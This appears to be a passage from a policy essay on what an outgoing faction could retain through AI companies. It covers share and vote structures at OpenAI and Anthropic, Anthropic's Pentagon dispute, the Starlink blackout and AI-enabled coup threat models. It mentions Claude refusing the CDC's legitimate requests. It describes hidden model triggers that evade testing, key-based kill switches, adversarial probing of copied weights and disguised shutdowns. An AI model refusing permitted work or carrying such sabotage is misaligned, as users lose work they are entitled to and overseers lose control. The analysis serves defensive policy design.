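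The stake also restrains ByteDance, which would lose its fee, the value of its shares and its American e-commerce business if it shut down the American service. An open threat to do so is therefore less believable than Pinochet's troop alert, by which he stood to lose little. But ByteDance would lose almost nothing by quietly changing the feed, unless someone found out. An outgoing faction that keeps shares in the business can therefore be reluctant to wreck a system but still willing to steer it.

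A government that licensed a departing faction's models could reduce the risk by securing the right to refuse any update and the right to keep running the last version it had accepted, on its own machines and without payment, if the faction ended the licence. ByteDance's contract may or may not include these terms.

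## OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–2026: shares, votes and board seats

ByteDance gave up most of its votes in the American TikTok business but kept a large claim on the income. The arrangements at two leading AI companies are nearly the reverse. A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while owning about a quarter of it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seven founders own about a tenth of the shares but hold a majority in most shareholder votes. Neither reorganisation involved anyone leaving government, and Anthropic's founders are still in charge, though they have planned for their departure. An outgoing faction's lawyers would probably still borrow from both, because each company has had to settle in detail who gets the money, who votes and who chooses the directors.

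### OpenAI's nonprofit takes a stake

Until 2025 the directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm. Investors' profits were capped, and any profit beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI wanted to drop the cap because it needed far more money, and half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the change. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, resisted that plan.

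The compromise took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its old position for shares worth about $130 billion and a right to more if the company reaches a set valuation. Its stake was 26 per cent. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-time backer, received 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Microsoft 27% Stake, Completes For-Profit Shift* (2025).

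The Foundation's control comes from a special share, separate from its 26 per cent stake. This share lets it choose almost the whole board and gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles do not define. Bracy (2026), a critic of the deal, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board.

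Microsoft has no comparable power over the board, but under the October 2025 terms it can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any model that reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly, the ability to match people at most kinds of work). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if someone verifies that OpenAI has built such a model. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services, according to Fortune (2025). A contract like Microsoft's might be more useful to an outgoing faction than the Foundation's special share, because the faction could keep using the models whoever ran the company.

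Both attorneys general set conditions. In Delaware, Kathy Jennings secured the Foundation's right to appoint and remove directors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, and that within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Jennings also examined whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, according to State AG Report's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. In California, Rob Bonta required the Foundation to keep operating as a genuine charity, and OpenAI promised to stay in the state, which keeps it under his supervision. Bracy says Bonta's office has confirmed it is still investigating OpenAI.

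Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The legal scholar Jesse Fried criticizes the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. Almost every Foundation director sits on both, and he says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, picked the company's board. Fried does not expect trouble from the present directors, but he thinks the arrangement has to work for decades, under future directors who are still unknown.

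The terms may not last that long. OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). If the structure keeps investors from paying a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement, Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law*.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

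Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and completed the sale the following month. Its charter divides money and votes among five classes of share:

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, shared among all of them |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
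| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions, including the election of the other three directors. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders keep 50.1 per cent of this vote however many shares the company issues. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but neither has a general vote.

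The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the filing, that they do not manage the company or set its strategy. Their influence comes mostly from choosing directors, though they can also block some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

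The right to appoint a majority of a board may not secure a majority of its votes. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. An outgoing faction that accepted "a majority of the board" would want to know who votes while a seat is empty.

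The founders' control lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, if most of them cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. After the founders' control lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders could not replace all the directors at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's share has no expiry date.

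Chile's guarantees weakened in practice as the old commanders retired. Anthropic's charter includes a similar process, which is better for everyone else because they can anticipate it. But a condition that depends on how many people remain can take a very long time to be met. If an outgoing faction named seven members in their thirties, three of them could easily still be members forty years later.

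It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, which Fried saw as an advantage because trustees would avoid anything that might provoke their removal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the new arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the people the trust oversees now hold much of the power to overrule it. The trust's agreement was not public in October 2026, so outsiders could not check every way it could be overruled.

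### A tenth of the profits and half of the votes

According to the filing, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company. The company therefore has about 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders own about 1.68 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own shares, and could give away 98 per cent without losing a say over the founders' share. Zinner gives the offer price as $83.

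| | Before any gifts | After giving away 80 per cent | After giving away 98 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' ordinary shares | 1,680 million | 336 million | 34 million |
| Value at $83 a share | $139 billion | $28 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Claim on profits | 9.9 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| General vote from the founders' share | 50.1 per cent | 50.1 per cent | 50.1 per cent |

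Their ordinary shares add a few votes, which they lose as they give the shares away. If each share carried one vote, 50.1 per cent of the votes would cost about $700 billion at the same price.

Now suppose that an outgoing faction held these rights in a company it had built. The faction could use its votes for a decision that hurts the company but helps its members in some other way, such as a cheap contract for another business they own. It gains from the decision if

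*B > aL*

where *B* is the private benefit, *L* is the loss to the company, and *a* is the faction's share of the profits. Take a benefit of $2 billion and a loss of $50 billion. With 9.9 per cent of the profits, the faction would bear nearly $5 billion of the loss and vote no. With 2 per cent it would bear $1 billion and vote yes. A new government might welcome a promise to give the money away as a sign of good faith, but if the votes stay where they are, the promise removes the main reason for the faction to use them carefully.

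The example overstates what Anthropic's founders can do. They cannot elect the trust's four directors, and the company has to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. An outgoing faction might well ask for a share like the founders' without a similar trust.

### What each right would be worth to an outgoing faction

Ordinary shares pay nothing unless the directors decide to distribute profits, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will pay no dividends. A faction that lived on dividends would depend on directors whom the new government might have chosen, though it could sell its shares if it found a buyer. A fixed share of revenue would suit the faction better, because no director decides whether to pay it. Chile's army had such a share under the copper law, and ByteDance may have something similar in its licence fee. The new government should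 prefer to offer ordinary shares, because their holders are paid last and lose money when the company does.

Some vetoes are easier to get around than others. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a board of independent directors override it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, and later spun off its ice-cream businesses. Gioino takes this account from a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter, who conclude that the directors brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They could block a renewal, but Unilever owned the brand and could make other arrangements without them.

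A veto over the release of AI models would be harder to get around. If the faction's old system already did the government's tax and police work, blocking every replacement would keep the government dependent on it. The faction could call each new model unsafe, without having to block anything openly political. The claim might sometimes be true, and an undefined phrase like the one in OpenAI's articles would make it hard to refute. A safety committee of this kind could block a model alone, whereas Chile's appointed senators needed allies in Congress to stop a reform.

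Access to information may be the smallest concession a new government can offer a faction, but only if the faction has no means of acting on what it learns. When Anthropic set up its trust, it gave the trustees advance notice of certain important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Such notice would be valuable to a faction afraid of a surprise, and it may calm things down, since a group that can see that no one is planning its arrest has less reason to strike early. But if the faction has also kept a working AI system, it can also learn from the notice when to use the system. A new government would therefore do well to settle who controls the model weights before it offers access to board papers.

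OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss managers on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back in four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). They had full legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

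In the short run, a new government might appoint the board of the faction's AI company and still be unable to replace the managers, if the engineers were loyal to them. It would need to offer the staff secure jobs before dismissing anyone at the top, as Slovo did with South African officials. This could change over time. The revolt worked because OpenAI could not replace its employees, and a laboratory in which AI systems did most of the engineering would need fewer of them. The right to appoint directors would then matter much more, both to a government that held it and to an outgoing faction that had kept it.

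### If a state took over an AI laboratory

A new government might decide that no private owner should keep the system that ran the police, and take the company. In the United States, the constitution requires "just compensation" for property that the government takes, which courts usually measure by market value. Before Anthropic's listing, Reuters journalists writing on KSL put its expected value at $1.5 trillion, so buying it at the market price would cost an enormous amount. The president also needs legal authority, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize the steel mills without it.

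The state could take control without buying the companies outright, since the two reorganisations show that control can be separated from the financial stake. It could take the votes and the right to appoint directors, and convert the owners' shares into non-voting ones like those that Amazon and Google hold. The owners would keep their income, so the compensation would have to cover only the votes. Nobody knows how a court would value those. The owners would argue for a large premium, since holding 50.1 per cent of the votes protects their money from a hostile board.

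A government paying full price would still have to decide what to value. Chile nationalised its large copper mines in 1971, and Allende's government deducted "excess profits" from the compensation, which left the biggest American owners with nothing until the military government settled with them a few years later. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, it told the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support. The shares were worthless on that assumption, so the shareholders got nothing. The same rule could greatly reduce the payment to an AI faction if most of its company's revenue came from police and surveillance contracts that the faction had awarded to the company, because a valuer could reasonably leave those contracts out.

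Buying the company would not end other parties' rights either. If a government took over OpenAI in 2027, Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models for another five years unless the government also ended or bought out Microsoft's contract. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, according to Zinner, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and a state that bought the company would take on those commitments. Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders, and their contracts set when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner sees no sign that a supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic, but a supplier friendly to the old owners could.

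Since the owners could still hide a copy of the weights, it would make sense to pay them in instalments over perhaps ten or fifteen years, and to stop paying anyone who turned out to have one. OpenAI's deal with its Foundation suggests also making part of the price depend on a later milestone. An outgoing faction could, for example, receive an extra payment if the system ran for five years under its new managers without sabotage. The government might stop paying the owners on a pretext, so a court or an escrow account outside its reach would have to hold the money.

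### Is equity the safest price?

Of the things an outgoing faction might ask for, shares have the best claim to be harmless. They cannot arrest anybody, and their value depends on the new order doing well. Suppose a faction keeps 10 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. If a coup would halve the company's value, because foreign customers leave and chip suppliers stop delivering, the faction loses $75 billion by attempting one. An army outside civilian command has no such stake in peace. Shares also leave a new government with ordinary tools, since it can tax them, regulate the company, or let new share issues dilute the faction's holding over the years. (That is exactly what the founders' share at Anthropic prevents, so the argument covers equity and not special voting rights.)

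The shares may not deter a coup, because their value depends on the company prospering, and a company can prosper under a dictatorship. A faction that expected its own restored government to cut taxes, drop lawsuits and hand out contracts might think the shares would be worth more after a coup. How much the shares restrained the faction would then depend on how foreigners reacted. Foreign reactions helped to restrain Pinochet in 1988 but may matter less to a company that sells mainly to its own state.

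The more serious objection is that AI profits could be large enough to buy political power back. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation is a charity under state supervision, but a faction with a holding that size could sell 3 per cent of it a year, which normal growth would replace, and spend the $5 billion on newspapers, candidates and lawyers. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, projected that the 2024 US federal elections would cost about $16 billion over two years. In a smaller country, $5 billion could pay for every party's campaign.

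The faction could use its money to gain power without winning an election. It could pay for the loyalty of people who already have power, as Hemedti did in Sudan, or it could buy chips and hire engineers to build another system. Money does not reliably win elections, and voters might turn against a party that the old rulers paid for. A ban on political spending would help limit donations but would do less to stop the faction from buying chips.

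A government could try to keep the restraint but remove the cash by forbidding the faction to sell its shares for twenty years and paying the dividends into a fund that covers only pensions and living costs. The members would stay rich on paper and would lose if the country fell into chaos, but they would have little to spend on politics. I think this is the best version of equity as an exit price, and also the one a frightened faction would be most likely to turn down. Shares that the owner cannot sell or move are the easiest for a later government to confiscate, so the commitment problem returns. The faction would want a foreign court, or a treaty that lets investors claim compensation abroad, to protect the shares. Without that protection, it would ask for voting rights as well.

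## Claude and Starlink in war: suppliers that keep control after delivery

An army that fights with someone else's AI model or satellite network depends on whoever builds or runs it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove Anthropic from its supply chain, partly over what the company might do to its Claude models. In September 2022, according to a Reuters investigation, Elon Musk ordered SpaceX engineers to cut Starlink satellite internet to Ukrainian troops during an advance. An outgoing faction that kept part of an AI system would be in a position much like Anthropic's or SpaceX's, depending on which part it kept, although neither company was leaving a government.

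### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had their own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, and it ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

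Users had to accept a usage policy for Claude. The military's policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, letting an AI system kill without a person in control). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

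Both limits were only promises, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree.

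Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. He also threatened to get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, but said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designations followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on their draft contract.

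### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so two courts reviewed what he did.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a product |
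| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Struck down the designation, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. The government had continued to negotiate a contract after the ban and was discussing work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

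Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted Lin's reading of the narrower law and held that it did not control the broader one. They also ruled that any mistake over the missing hearing was harmless, because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had failed to change Hegseth's mind.

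The wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was responding to Anthropic's public criticism, since the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was responding to the company's refusal of an essential contract term. The timing does not settle this, because Amodei announced the refusal and made the criticism in the same statement. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, because it lists the company's "hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

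Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Frazier argues that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

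### Could Anthropic change the model?

The government's whole technical case was Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights" and might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He described Claude as a black box, controlled by a hostile company, that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch, and the government offered Lin no evidence to the contrary. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. Ordinary software takes small updates, but a new Claude model replaces the old one completely. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests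 for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

The government's lawyers then dropped the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other black-box model. Their remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it.

The D.C. Circuit majority gave much the same answer to the kill-switch point. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude by training it, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority thus treated the power to train the next model as a form of control over the system the Pentagon uses now.

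The two sides were mostly talking about different moments. Anthropic was right about a model already in use, and the majority was right that the builder decides how the next one behaves. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial model. Nobody suspected malice, but the agency's staff could not do some of their work until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

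Tests before installation are the Pentagon's main protection, and they are better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000. Testers who try 20,000 typical requests would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing the fault, while an army that sends a million requests a day would run into it about ten times a day. Testers would do worse if the builder had chosen a trigger for the fault that they would never think to type.

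The majority's argument has two weaknesses. It applies to every company that trains models for the military, so replacing Anthropic only changes whose training the Pentagon has to trust. A customer that distrusts a new version can also keep the old one while it looks for another supplier. The Pentagon did roughly this when it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. How long a customer can wait depends on how quickly the old model loses its value.

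The Pentagon could escape this dependence by modifying the models itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) points out that the military needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but calls its strategy for acquiring the necessary rights conflicted. To modify the models alone, the Pentagon would need the weights, the training methods and skilled staff, which AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep.

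Katsas also raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Nothing in Lin's account suggests that the two contract limits could cause a shutdown, since they were not part of the software. Delay is a better argument for Katsas's worry. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception to a limit. If the military kept its word, a commander could have lost time waiting for an answer.

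Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to interfere.

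### Who should decide what the military may do with it

Trump and Hegseth framed the dispute as a question of command. In their view, the president and the people he appoints run the armed forces, and a company that sets limits on lawful operations is seizing a veto. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier the military cannot do without should not reserve control over lawful uses. This argument is close to the usual one against military command autonomy.

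Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right not to sell Claude for a narrow set of uses that he thought unsafe or undemocratic, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, the limits are ordinary terms of sale, and a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere.

In her dissent from the D.C. Circuit ruling, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law against deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She did not say that Anthropic's limits were wise, but she warned that its replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association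 CCIA, similarly describes the law as becoming a way to coerce suppliers.

The government's strongest argument is that it need not buy a model with conditions attached, which neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed. Its case for punishing the company is much weaker, because Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and offered to help with a handover. Trump and Hegseth also assume that lawful uses are acceptable, which Amodei disputed when he said that surveillance law was out of date. Congress could settle the question by limiting these uses itself, so that neither a company nor a secretary would decide alone.

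A faction giving up power could also demand limits on how its AI system is used. It might hand over the system on condition that the new police never use it to search for the faction's members. The faction could not use such a condition to overthrow the new government. But if the condition were only a promise in a contract, as Anthropic's limits were, the faction could not detect or prevent a breach. A technical lock would solve that problem, but whoever controlled the lock could also shut down the police's system. The new government might also treat the condition itself as a threat, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's limits.

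### The order to cut coverage near Kherson

Starlink sends internet traffic between small dishes on the ground and thousands of satellites that SpaceX runs. It reached Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and the army soon used it to fly drones and direct artillery. A unit may own its dish, but SpaceX uses software to control where dishes work. The company divides the map into hexagonal cells and can turn each one on or off.

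In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk, who runs SpaceX, had used this power in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory in the south. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region. Staff deactivated at least a hundred dishes, and the cells went dark on the company's internal map. The order also affected parts of Donetsk province in the east. The same people said Musk feared that Ukrainian gains might provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons.

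Ukrainian soldiers suddenly lost their communications. Drones watching Russian positions stopped sending pictures, and long-range artillery had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that troops failed to surround a Russian force at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson city, because of the blackout. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and Kherson city that November, so the order seems to have delayed the advance without stopping it.

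SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong, and pointed to an earlier statement that it was committed to serving Ukraine. Musk had written in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals there. The evidence for the blackout is fairly good, since the Financial Times reported in October 2022 that Ukrainian troops had lost Starlink during their advance, but the evidence for the order comes from people Reuters did not name.

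Reuters's account is more likely to be right than the other explanation for the lost signal, because three people described a direct order from Musk. The other explanation, which some Ukrainians suspected in 2022, is that SpaceX blocked service in occupied areas to keep Russian troops from using it, and Ukrainian units that advanced quickly could have entered cells the company had not yet turned on. Both things may have happened that autumn.

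With the Kherson order, SpaceX apparently cut off a service that soldiers were already using. People often confuse this with another episode from 2022, when Musk refused to turn on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian naval drone attack. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off the service there, but later corrected this to say that it had never been on.

### What Ukraine and the United States changed

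The Pentagon began paying SpaceX for some of Ukraine's Starlink service in June 2023, under a contract whose terms it has not published. SpaceX also set up Starshield, a version of the network for government customers. Isaacson writes that the arrangement lets American officials decide how and where Ukraine can use the service the Pentagon buys. Poland pays about $50 million a year for a large share of the other terminals.

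This made it harder for Musk to act alone, but it gave Washington some of the power over Ukraine's connection. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk said the report was false. Whatever happened in those talks, Ukraine could not have stopped Washington from ending the service.

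Ukraine has looked for substitutes but has not found enough. In April 2025 Eutelsat, a French satellite operator, had fewer than a thousand terminals there, paid for by Germany, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian commanders lost service along the whole front. The outage was accidental, but Ukrainian units had no more control over it than over the 2022 blackout.

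Ukraine has since used SpaceX's control to its advantage. After Russian forces began fitting Starlink dishes to attack drones, Ukraine and SpaceX agreed in February 2026 on a register of approved dishes, and SpaceX blocked all others in Ukraine. Russian units that relied on smuggled equipment lost their connections. Ukraine now has a say in which dishes work, although SpaceX still enforces the register.

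### Shutting a service down and shaping the next version

SpaceX has control through hosting because it runs Starlink and can deny the service within minutes. Anthropic can do nothing that quickly to a Claude model on a military network, but it has control through updates because it trains the next model.

A shutdown costs the customer roughly

*v × T*

where *v* is what the service is worth to it each day and *T* is the number of days it needs to find a replacement. A police force that needs 180 days to install another system would lose eighteen times as much as one that could switch in ten. A tested second supplier is therefore worth paying for, even if its system is worse. Ukraine's *v* was very high and its *T* was long, so it stayed with Starlink after 2022 despite the blackout.

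Soldiers notice a shutdown at once but may not know who ordered it. The reported order to cut Starlink coverage in September 2022 took nearly three years to become public. An outgoing faction that hosted the new government's AI could similarly hide a deliberate shutdown by claiming that a data centre had overheated, and it might need the system to fail for only one night.

Control through updates is slower and harder to see. The builder has to wait until the customer wants a new version, get the change past the customer's tests and hope that nobody notices afterwards. It cannot easily choose when the change takes effect unless it has hidden a trigger in the model. But an altered model can keep doing good work while favouring someone in a few cases, whereas a shutdown removes the service for everyone. ByteDance may have this kind of influence over the TikTok algorithm it licenses to its American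 successor.

An outgoing faction's options would depend on what it kept. The table assumes the new government has a working copy of the model in each case.

| What the faction keeps | Could it stop the government's service? | Could it change the government's model? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute that runs the service | Yes, at once | Yes, by swapping the files or the standing instructions | Starlink |
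| Its own copy of the weights, with no control over the government's machines | No | No | Neither |
| Only the team that trains new versions | No, though it could stop making new ones | Yes, in each new version that the government accepts | Claude |

Keeping the compute gives the faction the most immediate power, but a government can sometimes seize the machines quickly. Police can enter a data centre in their own country but not one abroad, just as Ukraine could not seize SpaceX's satellites. A new government should therefore have the system running on machines it controls before it signs the rest of the bargain. If that is impossible, the bargain should set an early date for transferring the hosting, and the faction's guarantees should begin only after the transfer.

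A faction with only a copy of the weights could not shut anything down, but it could privately test inputs on its copy until it found one that made the model misread a document or clear a suspicious payment. It could then submit that input to a ministry running the same model. The government could reduce this risk by retraining its own version so that the two copies behave differently. The larger danger is still that the faction would run its copy for its own purposes.

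The training team is the easiest of the three to leave in the faction's hands for a while. Its members can resign or take a job with the new government, which could also hire a second team to check their work. Anthropic's dispute suggests that the team should hand over the weights and a record of what they trained the model on with each version, and allow enough time for tests before anyone depends on that version. The government would still have to trust the team about whatever the tests missed.

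A contract also has to rule out locks that let a supplier cut off a model as if it were hosting it. A faction could deliver an encrypted model that runs only with a key it renews every month. The government would have the files, the chips and the electricity, but the faction could end the service by withholding the next key. Unlike Anthropic, the faction would have a kill switch, and it would not need access to the government's machines to use it. Inspectors could look for such a lock by running the model for several months on computers with no outside connection and their clocks set forward.

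## AI-enabled coups: what a faction with automated forces could do

Anthropic could shape the next version of a model and SpaceX could cut a connection, but neither had a force of its own. An outgoing faction that kept AI systems able to do the work of soldiers, hackers and planners might be able to take the government back. The fullest account of how this could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. It examines how one person or a small group could seize power by using AI systems for work that once needed many cooperating people.

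"AI-Enabled Coups" (April 2025) mostly discusses leaders who still hold office or still run an AI company, whereas a faction that has stepped down starts from a different position. The paper also assumes AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots as capable as soldiers. It described these capabilities as far beyond any existing system, and many of them still are.

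### Why plotters need other people to go along

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the ideas that the better-armed side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Few soldiers want to shoot their colleagues, and none wants to be on the losing side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce, as believably as they can, that the army is already with them. If nobody contradicts them, officers who dislike the coup fall in line, which makes the announcement true.

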